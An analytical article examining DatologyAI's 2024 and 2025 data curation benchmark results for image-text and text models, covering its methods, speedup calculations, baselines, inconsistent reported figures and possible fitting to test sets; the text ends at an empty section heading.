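# DatologyAI's 2024 data curation benchmarks: what was claimed, how it was measured and how far it has been checked

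## What did DatologyAI publish, and what does its curation consist of?

DatologyAI prepares training data for AI models. Ari Morcos, its chief executive, founded it with Bogdan Gaza and Matthew Leavitt. Morcos holds a doctorate in neuroscience and previously did research at DeepMind and Meta, according to DatologyAI's company page. The company announced itself in February 2024 with $11.65 million of seed funding and described its offer in the launch post as "data curation as a service". The software runs on the customer's own machines, where it reads stored data and streams selected examples to the customer's training code. Curation here means choosing, removing, reweighting and rewriting examples before a model trains on them.

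In November 2024 the company published its first measurements of how well its curation works, in two long technical posts. DatologyAI's *Technical Deep-Dive* on image-text data came first, followed by its *Technical Deep-Dive* on text. In each, the company ran a large public dataset through its curation software, trained standard models on the result, and compared them with models it had trained on public data. It reported higher accuracy for the same amount of training, the same accuracy for much less training, and small models that beat larger ones.

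These are a vendor's blog posts about its own product, and they were not peer reviewed. DatologyAI calls the text one "a blog post rather than an academic paper". Both end with an invitation to join the customer waitlist, and each has a short companion piece for customers that is more openly promotional. One companion piece tells buyers that accurate models are good for business. The commercial purpose doesn't make the numbers wrong, and the long posts give the model configurations, the test sets and the number of repeated runs, which is more detail than a product announcement usually offers.

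### Why choosing data might pay

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and trains by predicting each token from the ones before it. Its training budget is the number of tokens it processes during training, counting repeats. The image-text experiments count samples instead, each a picture with its caption. In one of the smaller runs, the budget was 512 million samples and the curated dataset contained 58 million, so the model went through the whole set almost nine times. Each token or sample takes a roughly fixed amount of computation, which grows with the size of the model and is measured in FLOPs (floating-point operations, such as one addition or multiplication). Halving the training budget for a given model therefore roughly halves the computation.

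Across many kinds of model, researchers have found that adding training data brings diminishing returns. Error falls roughly as P^(−ν), where P is the number of training examples and ν is a small positive number. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) cite an exponent of 0.095 for one large language model. At that rate, ten times the data leaves about 80% of the original error, and a hundred times leaves about 65%. They also note that going from 3% error to 2% might take ten times as much data, computing or energy.

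Morcos was a joint senior author on that paper. In an interview, Infinite Curiosity Pod's *Algorithmic Data Curation*, he explained the curve by saying that as a randomly gathered dataset grows, the model becomes less likely to learn anything new from the next example. If someone could choose the examples so that the model still learned something from each one, the returns should shrink more slowly.

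Sorscher and colleagues worked this out mathematically for a perceptron, one of the simplest learners, which separates two classes with a single flat boundary. In their setup, a "teacher" perceptron labels random points. A briefly trained "probe" perceptron then ranks the points by their distance from its own boundary, with the nearest counted as hardest. A new perceptron trains only on the hardest fraction. With no pruning, error falls in proportion to one over the number of examples. If the researcher always keeps the same fraction, error drops quickly at first and then returns to the same power law. If the researcher instead keeps a smaller and smaller fraction as the pool (the uncurated collection) grows, error falls at least exponentially with the size of the pruned set.

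This result depends on two conditions. The pool has to be large, because with little data, keeping the hard examples does worse than random sampling and keeping the easy ones works better. The ranking also has to be good. If the probe's boundary is 10 degrees off the teacher's, then with plenty of data, keeping less than 24% of the pool brings no further gain. At 20 degrees off, that limit rises to 46%.

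The team then tested real image classifiers and did see error fall faster than a power law on three standard datasets. The practical gain was modest on ImageNet, the largest of them. The best rankings let the team discard 20% of the images without losing accuracy, and most of the ten rankings they compared did worse. They noted that ImageNet was already carefully curated and predicted bigger gains on the huge unlabelled collections used to train modern models. The company's November 2024 posts are in effect an attempt to achieve those gains.

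*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) disputes this approach, arguing that methods which score each example and keep the top scorers are generally unsuited to keeping 30% of the data or less, and so cannot beat the power law. DatologyAI's largest text run cuts 540 billion tokens to 180 billion, just above that range, and its largest retrieval run cuts 1,024 million image-caption pairs to 205 million, which is within it. The objection does not apply directly, since the company also rebalances and rewrites data and does not rely on scores alone. But it does mean that the 2022 theory alone cannot support the commercial claim, which has to rest on the experiments.

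### What the software does to an example

DatologyAI sorts its image-text methods into five families and lists seven for text. Several of them depend on embeddings, long lists of numbers that work like positions on a map. CLIP, the type of model used in the image-text experiments, has one half that turns pictures into embeddings and another that does the same for text. Training moves each picture's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify a photo, the evaluator embeds a phrase such as "A photo of a dog" for every possible label and picks the label whose phrase is closest to the photo. To test retrieval, the evaluator ranks all the captions by closeness to a picture, or all the pictures by closeness to a caption, and checks whether the correct match ranks first.

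The crudest method is exact deduplication. The software computes a fingerprint (a SHA-512 hash) of every image or document and keeps one copy of any that match. Changing a single pixel changes the fingerprint, so this catches only perfect copies. Even so, it shrank RedPajama, the public text dataset used in the experiments, from about 1.2 trillion tokens to 774 billion. For text, the software also deletes repeated strings of words. DatologyAI does not say how long the strings are, and it describes this step once as a search across the whole dataset and once as a search within single documents. The company's baseline was also the deduplicated RedPajama, so removing duplicate documents does not contribute to the gains it reports.

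Heuristic filters, which apply to text only, are simple rules for removing documents that are mostly white space, very short, full of hashtags or made up of repeated lines. The company does not publish its full list of rules or their settings, but this matters little here because it found that most of the rules had hardly any effect on RedPajama, whose makers had already cleaned it.

Model-based filtering uses a trained model instead of rules. The company trains a model on high-quality reference datasets, scores every example in the pool with it, and drops those with low scores. It reports that the make-up of the reference data strongly affected the final result, but does not disclose the reference datasets, the filtering model or the cut-off. It chose reference data "known to be in-domain with respect to our evaluation tasks", so the filter favours examples that resemble the test material.

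Finding near-duplicates requires embeddings. On Infinite Curiosity Pod, Morcos gave the example of a product photo that one shopping site has cropped and another has changed the colours of. The fingerprints differ, but the embeddings are almost the same, so the software can drop one copy. Similar examples that are not copies are harder to handle, because a model needs some of them. Morcos said a model needs few pictures of elephants, which look much alike, but many of dogs, which vary a lot. The software has to estimate what the concepts are, and how varied each one is, from how the embeddings cluster, which he called an open research problem. The posts point to related published methods such as SemDeDup, whose first author, Amro Abbas, is also a core contributor to the image-text post. DatologyAI says its own version needs less manual tuning, but does not say which embedding model it uses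 or how close two examples must be before it removes one.

Target distribution matching also uses closeness, but to add examples. DatologyAI takes a set of examples that resemble the tasks it cares about, finds their neighbours in the pool, and upsamples them so that they appear more often in training. The company acknowledges the risk that a model can improve on the benchmarks and get worse in practice. It says it limited the upsampling and made sure that no test questions were in the training data, but it doesn't give the limit or the target datasets. It also argues that its customers usually know in advance what their model is for, so they would want curation aimed at a known task. That is a fair reply for a customer, but it is less helpful for judging how far a benchmark gain would carry over to other uses.

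The methods described so far keep, drop or repeat examples, whereas recaptioning and rephrasing rewrite them. Many good pictures on the web have uninformative captions, such as a camera's file name, and filtering would throw these pictures out. DatologyAI keeps the picture and has an existing vision-language model write a new caption. For text, an existing language model rewords a document, for example in the style of an encyclopedia or as questions and answers. Rephrasing extends published work by Pratyush Maini, a core contributor to the text post, and colleagues, who reported a threefold reduction in training compute. Having a model invent training text from nothing carries a known risk. Morcos explained in Imbue's *Ari Morcos, DatologyAI* that generative models over-represent what is common and lose what is rare, and that repeated training on their output makes this worse. The company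 prefers rewording because it keeps the facts of the source document. DatologyAI reports that the variety of prompts and the share of rephrased text both mattered a good deal, but it publishes neither. It also does not name the rewriting models for images or text.

Source mixing, again for text only, changes each collection's share of the blend. RedPajama combines web pages with computer code, scientific papers, books, Wikipedia and a question-and-answer site, in proportions that nobody had set systematically. The company trained much smaller models on different blends, fitted a rule to the results and used it to predict a good blend for the large model. It did not include the chosen blend in the post.

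The two posts give the batch size and identify which runs had a second random seed, but they don't disclose what share of the training text was machine-written or how much each method contributed to the overall gain. Morcos gave the general reason in a 2026 talk, written up as AI Engineer's *Data Quality is the Compute Multiplier* (2026), where he noted that commercial incentives discourage the publication of valuable curation methods.

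### Better, faster, smaller

The company sums up its results with these three words, each of which refers to a different comparison. "Better" means higher average accuracy for the same training budget. "Faster" means reaching a baseline model's accuracy on a smaller budget. "Smaller" means that a model with fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), trained on curated data, matches or beats a larger model trained on other data. A smaller model is cheaper to run. In the image-text experiments, the smaller CLIP model needs 5.7 billion FLOPs per picture and the larger one 14.8 billion, and the company derives its figure of 2.6 times lower cost per query from that ratio. DatologyAI treats such FLOP ratios as an approximate upper bound on the real saving.

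"Faster" yields the biggest numbers. The company first trains a baseline model on a fixed budget and notes its final accuracy, then finds how much curated data the same kind of model needs to get there:

speedup = baseline's training budget ÷ curated budget that reaches the baseline's final accuracy

compute saving = 1 − (1 ÷ speedup)

The main text result is a 7.7x speedup over a model trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama. Dividing 180 billion by 7.7 gives about 23 billion curated tokens. The saving is 1 − 1/7.7, or 87% (the company reports 86.9%, presumably from the unrounded speedup).

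Speedup and compute saving give quite different impressions of the same result. Doubling a speedup from 10 to 20 raises the saving only from 90% to 95%. The speedup also becomes large when the baseline has nearly stopped improving. In one of the company's examples, a model training on RedPajama needed about five times the compute to improve from 41.8% to 46.4%. A dataset that brought the model to 46.4% with the original compute would have a fivefold speedup and an advantage of 4.6 percentage points. A buyer should ask for both figures, since both correctly describe the result.

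The formula also leaves out the compute used for curation, which includes embedding hundreds of billions of tokens and rewording some of them with a language model. DatologyAI lists a "substantial net savings" after accounting for curation among its design requirements but gives no figure for the compute that curation uses. Sorscher and colleagues had already suggested spreading the compute for pruning over many models trained on the same pruned dataset. A customer who curates once and trains twenty models can nearly ignore the curation compute, but a customer who trains only one has to subtract all of it from the 87% saving.

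## What did the image-text experiments find?

The largest speedup in the November 2024 posts, 43.3x, comes from the image-text experiments. Their data came from DataComp, a public competition in building datasets. In *DATACOMP*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) gathered 12.8 billion image-caption pairs from the web, named the collection CommonPool, and fixed the training code so that competitors could change only the data. They also removed repeated link-and-caption pairs, unsafe material and near-copies of the test images, so the "raw" data in these experiments had already been partly filtered.

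DatologyAI took pools of 256 million, 512 million and 1,024 million pairs from this collection. It developed two recipes, one for retrieval and one for classification, which use the same methods with different settings. The company kept those settings fixed as the pools and training budgets grew, even though it cites research showing that curation works best when tuned to pool size and training budget. A customer who tuned the settings might therefore get better results than the published ones.

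Most of the models are CLIP ViT-B/32, which divides each image into squares 32 pixels wide and needs the least compute of CLIP's three standard sizes. The company trained this model on its curated data and on two baselines. The raw baseline is the unfiltered pool. For the sophisticated baseline, the company removed exact duplicate images, scored every image-caption pair with an existing CLIP model and kept the 30% whose captions fit best. Gadre and colleagues had found that this filter works best when it keeps about 30%, so the company chose a fair setting. But the filter is simple, and better public methods existed by 2024.

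DatologyAI used 3 retrieval tests and 25 classification tests. It left 7 more tests out of its classification averages because models scored close to chance on them and did not improve steadily with training. It judged this from models trained on raw data, which guards against dropping tests where its curated data did badly.

Most experiments used three random seeds, meaning three training runs from different random starting points, but the runs of 1.28 billion and 5.12 billion samples used only one. Having a single seed hardly matters for a gap of 11 points, but a gap of less than one point could be due to chance.

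### Results at 5.12 billion samples

These are the scores for the largest pool and the longest training budget that the company used for all three kinds of data:

| Tests | Curated | Raw baseline | Sophisticated baseline | Speedup over raw | Speedup over sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 75.3% | 64.0% | 65.9% | 43.3x | 28.6x |
| Classification | 59.5% | 50.4% | 56.6% or 56.7% | 13.2x | 2.88x or 4.5x |

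Retrieval improves a lot over both baselines. Classification improves by 9.1 percentage points over raw data but only 2.9 over the sophisticated baseline, so that baseline, a free and well-known filter, accounts for about two thirds of the improvement.

DatologyAI describes its retrieval score as average performance on Flickr, MSCOCO and SugarCrepe. Flickr and MSCOCO are ordinary caption-matching tests. SugarCrepe asks the model to tell a correct caption from a slightly altered one, so guessing gets about half the answers right. The same model averages 61.1% on Flickr and MSCOCO alone, so a plain average of the three tests would require an impossible 103.7% on SugarCrepe to produce the headline score. The score is possible if each of SugarCrepe's seven parts counts as a separate test. In that case, the model averages about 79% on SugarCrepe, which has seven ninths of the weight in the headline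 score.

So the 75.3% mostly measures whether the model notices small errors in captions. But the gain doesn't depend on SugarCrepe. In a separate comparison that used a larger model and excluded SugarCrepe, the retrieval recipe beat the company's own caption-score filter by 13.4 points.

DatologyAI's 61.1% is also slightly higher than the score of a comparable model from outside the company. A ViT-B/32 trained on MetaCLIP, a well-curated public dataset of 2.5 billion pairs, averages 59.8% on the same two tests after 12.8 billion samples. DatologyAI's model trained on 40% as many samples, and with smaller batches, which usually hurt CLIP's performance. The company acknowledges that some public ViT-B/32 models do better than its own, mainly those trained on 34 billion samples or on larger images.

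### How much training 43x represents

A speedup of 43.3x means the model matched the raw baseline's 64.0% after about 118 million curated samples (5,120 million divided by 43.3). But the shortest budget was 128 million samples, so the company must have got the figure by interpolating between measured points or from a checkpoint partway through a run. "About 40x" would be a safer claim, since 5,120 divided by 128 is 40.

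The 43.3x speedup is so high partly because the raw baseline had almost stopped improving. Starting from 52% retrieval accuracy, the company found that ten times the compute added 18.4 points on curated data but less than 4.5 on raw data. Raising the target by 1.9 points, from the raw baseline's score to the sophisticated baseline's, cuts the speedup to 28.6x.

The curated retrieval set held only 205 million pairs and the classification set 179 million. Training at the full budget of 5.12 billion samples therefore took about 25 passes through the retrieval set and nearly 29 through the classification set, compared with 5 through the raw pool. Models trained on the curated data still performed better, despite seeing far fewer distinct examples. A customer with a larger pool could repeat examples less often, and the company found that classification accuracy rose with pool size.

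To show that raw data has a ceiling, DatologyAI trained a model on 8,192 million raw samples. It scored 63.1%, against 69.9% for a model trained on 256 million curated ones. Yet the raw model in the table scored higher, 64.0%, after less training. Repetition may also explain this result, because the longer raw run probably used a smaller pool. The curated model in this comparison drew on the 512-million pool, and a raw run on that pool would have used every pair 16 times. If this explanation is right, the ceiling comes partly from the pool's size and not just from the lack of curation.

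### Figures that disagree

The post gives the classification speedup over the sophisticated baseline as 2.88x in its opening summary and 4.5x in its results section. Each figure comes with a matching compute saving (65.3% and 77.5%), so the discrepancy is more than a one-digit typo. A 2.88x speedup implies about 1.8 billion curated samples, and 4.5x implies about 1.1 billion. The better figure to use is 2.88x, because DatologyAI's companion piece for customers gives similar numbers, "3x" and 67%. The copy of the post on DatologyAI's current website still contains both speedups.

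The post also reports a retrieval gain of 9.2 points over the sophisticated baseline, but the scores imply 9.4. The relative gain printed beside it, 14.3%, matches 9.4, so 9.2 is probably the error. This discrepancy is trivial. The classification speedup matters more because it is the company's weakest headline result and the one that a buyer who already filters by caption score would care about most.

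### Smaller models

For the "smaller" claim, the company trained a CLIP ViT-S/32, the model behind its figure of 2.6x cheaper queries. It has 63 million parameters, compared with 151 million for the ViT-B/32. After training on 2,048 million samples of retrieval-curated data, it scored 71.8%. With the same training FLOPs, the ViT-B/32 scored 63.0% when trained on the sophisticated baseline and 58.5% when trained on raw data, which put the smaller model ahead by 8.8 and 13.3 points.

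Matching the FLOPs favours the small model a little. Each sample costs the larger model 2.6 times as much, so it got through only about 790 million samples. But the result survives a harder comparison. Even after 5,120 million samples, which took about six and a half times the small model's training compute, the larger model reached only 65.9% on the sophisticated baseline. For retrieval, then, a customer really could swap in a smaller model and get better results. (The companion piece gives the small model's budget as 512 million samples, a quarter of the figure in the technical post.)

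The case for the small model is weak on classification. It scored 51.6% after 512 million samples, 1.7 points above the larger model trained on the sophisticated baseline at equal FLOPs. With its full training budget, the larger model reaches about 56.6%. A company that can afford that full training would give up accuracy for cheaper queries by choosing the small model, at least at the budget reported here.

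### Did it beat the DataComp leaderboard?

DatologyAI also reports that its data outperforms the top leaderboard entries in DataComp's "large" filtering track. Entrants start from 1.28 billion pairs and train a ViT-B/16, which needs more compute than the ViT-B/32, for 1.28 billion samples. Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) produced the top entry, described in *Data Filtering Networks*, by training a model specifically to judge which pairs are worth keeping. DatologyAI also compared its data with the organisers' own best filter, which combines caption scores with similarity to ImageNet pictures.

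DatologyAI's pool was a fifth smaller than the competitors' pool, and it tried to correct for this. It ran the simple caption-score filter on its own pool and subtracted that score from its result. It then subtracted the organisers' caption-score result from each rival's. The gains in this table are what remained, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Average of 38 tests | Gain over caption-score filter | Retrieval average | Gain over caption-score filter |
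|---|---|---|---|---|
| DatologyAI, classification recipe | 56.68% | 4.6 | – | – |
| DatologyAI, retrieval recipe | – | – | 59.9% | 13.4 |
| Data Filtering Networks | 56.0% | 3.1 | 53.4% | 6.8 |
| Organisers' best filter | 53.7% | 0.8 | 49.8% | 3.2 |

The correction is reasonable, and it also adjusts for some of the differences between the two training set-ups, but it assumes that a smaller pool lowers every method's score by the same number of points. It raises DatologyAI's lead on the 38-test average from 0.7 points to 1.5. It barely changes the retrieval comparison, because the two caption-score filters scored nearly the same on retrieval.

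I would not put much weight on the 0.7 difference, because it comes from a single training run and the 38 tests include the seven that DatologyAI excludes elsewhere as noisy. The company cites its lead on VTAB, a varied group of 12 classification tests (58.7% against 55.5%), as evidence that its data is broadly good, but four of those tests are also on its list of noisy ones. Data Filtering Networks did better on the ImageNet-related tests. At most, the average supports the claim that DatologyAI's curation roughly matches the best public filter while drawing from a smaller pool.

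The retrieval lead of 6.5 points is too large to dismiss in this way, but the dataset behind it may not qualify for DataComp's filtering track. In that track, as Gadre and colleagues set it up, competitors choose a subset of CommonPool and submit only a list of sample identifiers. They may repeat identifiers to upsample, and they may use the test sets' training images, but they cannot submit new captions. DatologyAI's pipeline rewrites captions, and the company later wrote that this had greatly improved retrieval. The retrieval dataset would therefore belong in DataComp's other track, "Bring Your Own Data", where competitors may add outside material. The classification dataset might qualify for the filtering track if it contains no rewritten captions, but the company has not disclosed whether it contains any.

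DatologyAI compares itself with one entry from that other track in a separate part of the post. Nguyen and colleagues kept the original captions for the best-matching 30% of the pool and used BLIP2, a public captioning model, to write new ones for the rest. Their data scored 58.8% on the same retrieval average, against DatologyAI's 59.9%. The lead over this rival, which also rewrites captions, is 1.1 points rather than 6.5, again from one run, though from a smaller pool. Later work also suggests that captions account for much of the difference. *HQ-CLIP* (2025) used vision-language models to improve captions in DataComp data and gained 8.6 points on MSCOCO and 11.7 on Flickr over Data Filtering Networks, with the same dataset size and training settings.

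### Specialised recipes against general datasets

DatologyAI tuned one dataset for retrieval and another for classification, then mostly scored each on the task it was tuned for. Most of the public datasets it compares them with were built for general use. *HYPE* (2024), a paper on another filtering method, objects to a related approach in a DataComp entry, which selected data by its similarity to the 38 test sets, because the curator has to know the tests before filtering.

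However, the company points out that customers know their tasks in advance, and independent research confirms that different tasks need different data. Ghosh, Udandarao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining*, counted the objects in sample images and found that ImageNet pictures tend to show one object while MSCOCO pictures show several. They then built training batches to suit each task, with a wide range of concepts for classification and scenes with many objects for retrieval. Both types of batch beat random sampling, by up to 7% on ImageNet and 9.1% on retrieval.

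The main rival also used some knowledge of the tasks. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned their filter on the training sets of ImageNet, MSCOCO and Flickr, which raised the 38-test average from 55.0% to 56.0% and ImageNet accuracy from 62.4% to 67.8%. The objection therefore only slightly weakens the leaderboard comparison. It weakens the claim of a 28.6x retrieval speedup more, because the sophisticated baseline has neither knowledge of the task nor new captions. A customer who knows the task could also tune a public method to it, and the experiments include no such baseline.

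### The June 2025 models

Seven months later, the company published a second round of results in *CLIP Gets a Data Upgrade*. The company started with the 10 billion pairs it could still download from CommonPool's 12.8 billion and cut them to about 1 billion. It again used separate recipes for the two kinds of task. It also changed its approach to captions. In 2024, rewritten captions had not helped classification, which the company attributed partly to their length, since classification tests use short phrases.

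DatologyAI then compared its model with SigLIP 2, a family of image-text models with a more elaborate training method. DatologyAI's ViT-B/32 scored 76.91% on ImageNet after training on 13 billion samples, while SigLIP 2 scored 74.0% after 40 billion. DatologyAI's model matched SigLIP 2 after about 5 billion samples, an eighth as many. Its lead was similar on ImageNet v2, a newer set of test pictures for the same categories (70.2% against 67.1%), so it is unlikely that the recipe merely suited the original test images. But *SigLIP 2* (2025) describes models that handle many languages, while DatologyAI tuned its model for classification and tested it in English.

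The retrieval results were weaker. At the ViT-B/32 size, DatologyAI's model scored slightly higher than SigLIP 2 on MSCOCO and lower on Flickr, and its larger models trailed. The company attributes this to SigLIP 2's extra training objectives and to its own shorter training, which used at most 20 billion samples. That is plausible, but it also means better data did not make up for a better training method here.

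These results are stronger than the 2024 ones because the comparison is with a leading model rather than a baseline that DatologyAI trained itself. They are less useful for judging how much the curation improved in between. ImageNet accuracy for the ViT-B/32 rose from 63.2% to 76.91%, but the pool had grown tenfold and the training budget two and a half times. The batch size had also quadrupled, from about 8,000 to 32,768, according to DatologyAI's model card for the released weights. The company had pointed out in 2024 that larger batches improve CLIP training.

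## What did the text experiments find?

DatologyAI compared its curated text data with the best public datasets available at the time, and its data beat the strongest of them by 4.4 percentage points.

The text experiments started with RedPajama, an open imitation of the data that Meta used to train its first Llama model. About 87% of its 1.2 trillion tokens come from web pages. Most of these pages are from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and the rest are from C4, an older dataset that had already been cleaned. The remaining 13% is books, code and other sources. RedPajama's makers had cleaned the Common Crawl pages with several quality filters, one of which favoured pages that resemble Wikipedia.

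The company took a pool of 540 billion tokens from the deduplicated RedPajama and reduced it to 180 billion. The headline results come from this 180-billion-token dataset, the largest version of DAIT (DatologyAI Text). For shorter runs of 20 and 60 billion tokens, the company used pools three, six and ten times the size of the final dataset. Each curated dataset was about as large as the training budget, so the text models, unlike the image-text models, saw most of their data only once.

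DatologyAI trained standard language models with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in their training data. The company repeated most runs with a second random seed but trained the 2.7B model on RedPajama only once, so the 7.7x speedup depends on a single baseline run.

It used six public datasets as baselines: RedPajama itself, C4, RefinedWeb, FineWeb, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM. FineWeb-Edu's makers had a large language model score 500,000 pages from FineWeb for educational value. They trained a small classifier on those scores and used it to discard 92% of FineWeb. DCLM's makers started with 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text. They applied simple rules, removed duplicates and kept the 10% of documents that a fast word-based classifier scored highest. They had trained this classifier to recognise text like that in OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of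 instructions with model-written answers, and the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five".

The company scored every model on 15 tests. Fourteen are multiple-choice or yes/no tests, on subjects from school science to everyday social situations. In the other, LAMBADA, the model must predict the last word of a story passage. On the multiple-choice tests, the evaluator picks the permitted answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. Guessing would score about 30% on average. The company ran the tests twice on each model, once with no worked examples in the prompt (0-shot) and once with five (5-shot).

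### Results at 2.7 billion parameters

These are the average scores after 180 billion tokens of training, with DAIT's speedup over each baseline:

| Dataset | 5-shot accuracy | 0-shot accuracy | DAIT's speedup, 5-shot | DAIT's speedup, 0-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIT | 60.5% | 57.0% | – | – |
| DCLM | 56.1% | 54.0% | 3.3x or 3.4x | 2.8x |
| FineWeb-Edu | 54.4% | – | 4.6x | 3.4x |
| RedPajama | 52.0% | 49.7% | 7.7x | 9.1x |

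The DCLM row matters most to a buyer, because anyone can download DCLM for free. Switching from RedPajama to DCLM gains 4.1 points, about half of what DAIT gains. A customer would be paying for the remaining 4.4 points. That gap is very unlikely to be chance, since the standard error across seeds is about 0.1 points for both datasets.

DAIT's lead is spread across many tests. It matched or beat every other dataset on 11 of the 15 tests at 5-shot and on 10 at 0-shot. FineWeb-Edu's advantage over other public datasets, by contrast, comes mainly from three benchmarks of school and academic knowledge (ARC, MMLU and OpenBookQA).

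The posts give different figures for the speedup over DCLM. The technical post gives 3.4x in its summary and results but 3.3x in its closing section, and its three figures for compute savings range from 69.4% to 70.6%. DatologyAI's shorter post for customers, dated 25 November, gives 3.3x in the body and 2.8x in the summary. The 2.8x is the 0-shot speedup mislabeled as 5-shot, so the summary understates the 5-shot result. The copy on DatologyAI's current website has the same error. These inconsistencies don't change the main finding, since 3.3x and 3.4x both mean that training on about 54 billion curated tokens matched training on 180 billion DCLM tokens.

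DAIT, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu all scored about the same in the smallest experiment, which trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. The company reports clear wins for DAIT at every other combination of model size and training budget it tried. A customer planning a very small training run would therefore have had little reason to pay for curation.

### Smaller models and longer training

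The 1.3B model trained on 180 billion tokens of DAIT scored 56.5% at 5-shot, and the 2.7B model trained on the same number of DCLM tokens scored 56.1%. The 0.4-point gap is less than twice its standard error, so it is safer to call the smaller model "as good as" the larger one than "better". At equal FLOPs, the larger model trains on only about 86 billion tokens and scores 54.6%, 1.9 points below the smaller model.

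The 0-shot scores are less favourable. At equal FLOPs the small model leads by only 0.6 points (52.9% against 52.3%), and at equal tokens it trails the larger DCLM model by 1.1. Many customers would accept that loss of accuracy because the small model costs up to 2.1 times less per query. However, its 5-shot accuracy is also 4 points lower than that of the 2.7B model trained on DAIT.

The company also tested whether more training could make up for worse data. It compared a 1.3B model trained on 600 billion tokens of RedPajama with a model trained on 60 billion tokens of DAIT. The RedPajama model still scored 2.0 points lower at 5-shot (51.1% against 53.1%) and 2.3 points lower at 0-shot.

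This is better evidence than the equivalent image-text experiment, where repetition may have held the raw model back. RedPajama had 774 billion tokens after deduplication, so the long run did not need to repeat any. The two models also drew on about the same amount of source text, because the company had made the 60 billion DAIT tokens from a pool of 600 billion. The small DAIT model also beat a larger model trained on RedPajama, which is arguably a more realistic use of so much compute than a long run on a small model. The larger model, with 2.7B parameters and 180 billion training tokens, reached 52.0% using about 60% of the long run's compute. The small DAIT model scored higher using a tenth of the long run's compute.

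### Did the company fit its data to the tests?

DatologyAI trained its filters on data that resembles the test material and upsampled text close to its target tasks. Apple researchers measured how much this can achieve by itself in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025). They took questions from the training sets of ten common benchmarks, eight of which are also in DatologyAI's suite. They then ranked web documents by their closeness to any one of those questions and kept the top 10%. With the same pool of web text, DCLM's filter needed 1.8 times as much compute as this method to reach the same accuracy. On another pool, the best existing filters needed 2.5 to 2.8 times as much.

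The Apple team then tested its models on 39 other benchmarks. A 7B model trained on the targeted data had beaten the DCLM model on the ten target benchmarks, 66.5% to 64.8%, but it lost on the other 39, 44.2% to 46.3%. So a dataset can produce a model that beats DCLM's on the standard tests but is worse at other things. If targeting gave DatologyAI a 1.8x speedup too, its other methods would account for a speedup over DCLM of about 1.9x, not 3.4x. This estimate is rough because the models and training budgets were different.

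DCLM also had some help from benchmarks, because its makers chose the examples for their classifier by trying out candidates and checking the benchmark scores. Targeting can be broad. When the Apple researchers targeted the 39 varied benchmarks instead, their model did about as well as DCLM's on those and slightly better on the ten it had not targeted. The breadth of DatologyAI's targets therefore matters, but the company has not disclosed it or separated the tests that guided its curation from any that did not.

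In response to concerns about overfitting, DatologyAI says, among other things, that it limited upsampling. But the filter can still favour documents that resemble the tests without repeating any of them.

Keeping test questions out of the training data rules out the crudest kind of cheating, but it does little to rule out fitting. When the Apple researchers removed documents that overlapped with the test questions, the average score fell only from 62.5% to 62.3%. They also point out that the usual check, which searches for matching strings of words, cannot detect a question that a model has reworded. DAIT contains reworded text, and DatologyAI doesn't say how it checked for overlap.

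Leaked questions are probably not a large problem. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) audits samples from four training datasets for overlap with 12 benchmarks. For nine of the benchmarks, fewer than 0.3% of the questions had a match in any sample. Overlap was higher for BoolQ, SciQ and MMLU, all of which DatologyAI uses. It was highest in FineWeb-Edu, a rival to DatologyAI's dataset, and consisted of shared background passages rather than answers.

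The company argues that if DAIT had merely taught the models the tests, its gains should be larger at 0-shot, where the prompt contains no examples. In the company's own scores, DAIT's average lead over the external baselines is instead smaller at 0-shot (5.8 points) than at 5-shot (7.1 points). DCLM's lead over the other baselines is about the same in both settings, and FineWeb-Edu's is larger at 0-shot.

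*Gaperon* (2025) offers a check on this reasoning because it deliberately trained one version of its English-French language models on benchmark test questions. Across seven tests, the contaminated 8B model beat the version that had not seen the questions by an average of 4.2 points at 5-shot and 9.3 at 0-shot, and the 0-shot gain was larger on every test. DatologyAI said overfitting would produce this pattern, and DAIT shows the opposite, so DatologyAI's models probably did not memorise test questions.

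The argument is weaker against a subtler kind of fitting, in which the training text has the same format as the tests. DatologyAI rewrites some documents as questions and answers, which is also the format of a 5-shot prompt. In a later paper, *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025), the company raised the share of conversational text in RedPajama from under 4% to 50%, which lifted a small model's 5-shot accuracy from 43.2% to 44.1%. That gain of 0.9 points is small, but the company's argument depends on a difference of only 1.3 points. Learning to use examples in a prompt is also a real skill, so a customer might value the gain even if it came from the format.

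### Different ingredients

FineWeb-Edu and DCLM consist entirely of web pages, while the company could also use RedPajama's books, papers, code and Wikipedia, in whatever proportions it chose. The non-web sources can't explain the result by themselves, since the unmodified RedPajama contains them too and scores 4.1 points below DCLM. Some indirect evidence also suggests that they help little on tests like these. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, selecting web pages that resemble Wikipedia or the question-and-answer site StackExchange barely changed the average score on the ten benchmarks, and selecting pages that resemble scientific papers or code lowered it by more than 3 points. But those experiments used web pages similar to these sources rather than the sources themselves, and a well-chosen blend might still help. The books are also a practical problem,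 because RedPajama's distributors have since withdrawn them over reported copyright infringement.

DatologyAI was also at a disadvantage because it chose 180 billion tokens from a pool only three times as large, whereas the final filters for DCLM and FineWeb-Edu kept about a tenth of their pools. The company found that larger pools gave better datasets, although for the 2.7B model the benefit had nearly levelled off between six and ten times the final size. The Apple results also suggest that keeping a third was too lenient for a model of this size. In those results, keeping the top 3% of the text worked best for training runs of 10^20 FLOPs, and keeping the top 30% worked best for runs of 10^23. DatologyAI's largest run used about 3 × 10^21, so its filters would probably have done better with more text to choose from. This is a good reason to doubt that the company had the easier task, but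 it doesn't show whether the data was fitted to the tests.

The reworded text is the biggest difference between DAIT and its rivals. Models helped select what went into FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, but DatologyAI also used one to reword documents. A rewriting model may have been trained on trillions of tokens and could add some of that information to the text, so DAIT's 180 billion tokens may include information that RedPajama never contained. The gain is still real, because a customer can use a rewriting model too, but the comparison with DCLM is partly between rewritten and unrewritten text. DatologyAI could have made a stronger baseline by rewriting DCLM with the published rephrasing method it builds on.

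### BeyondWeb

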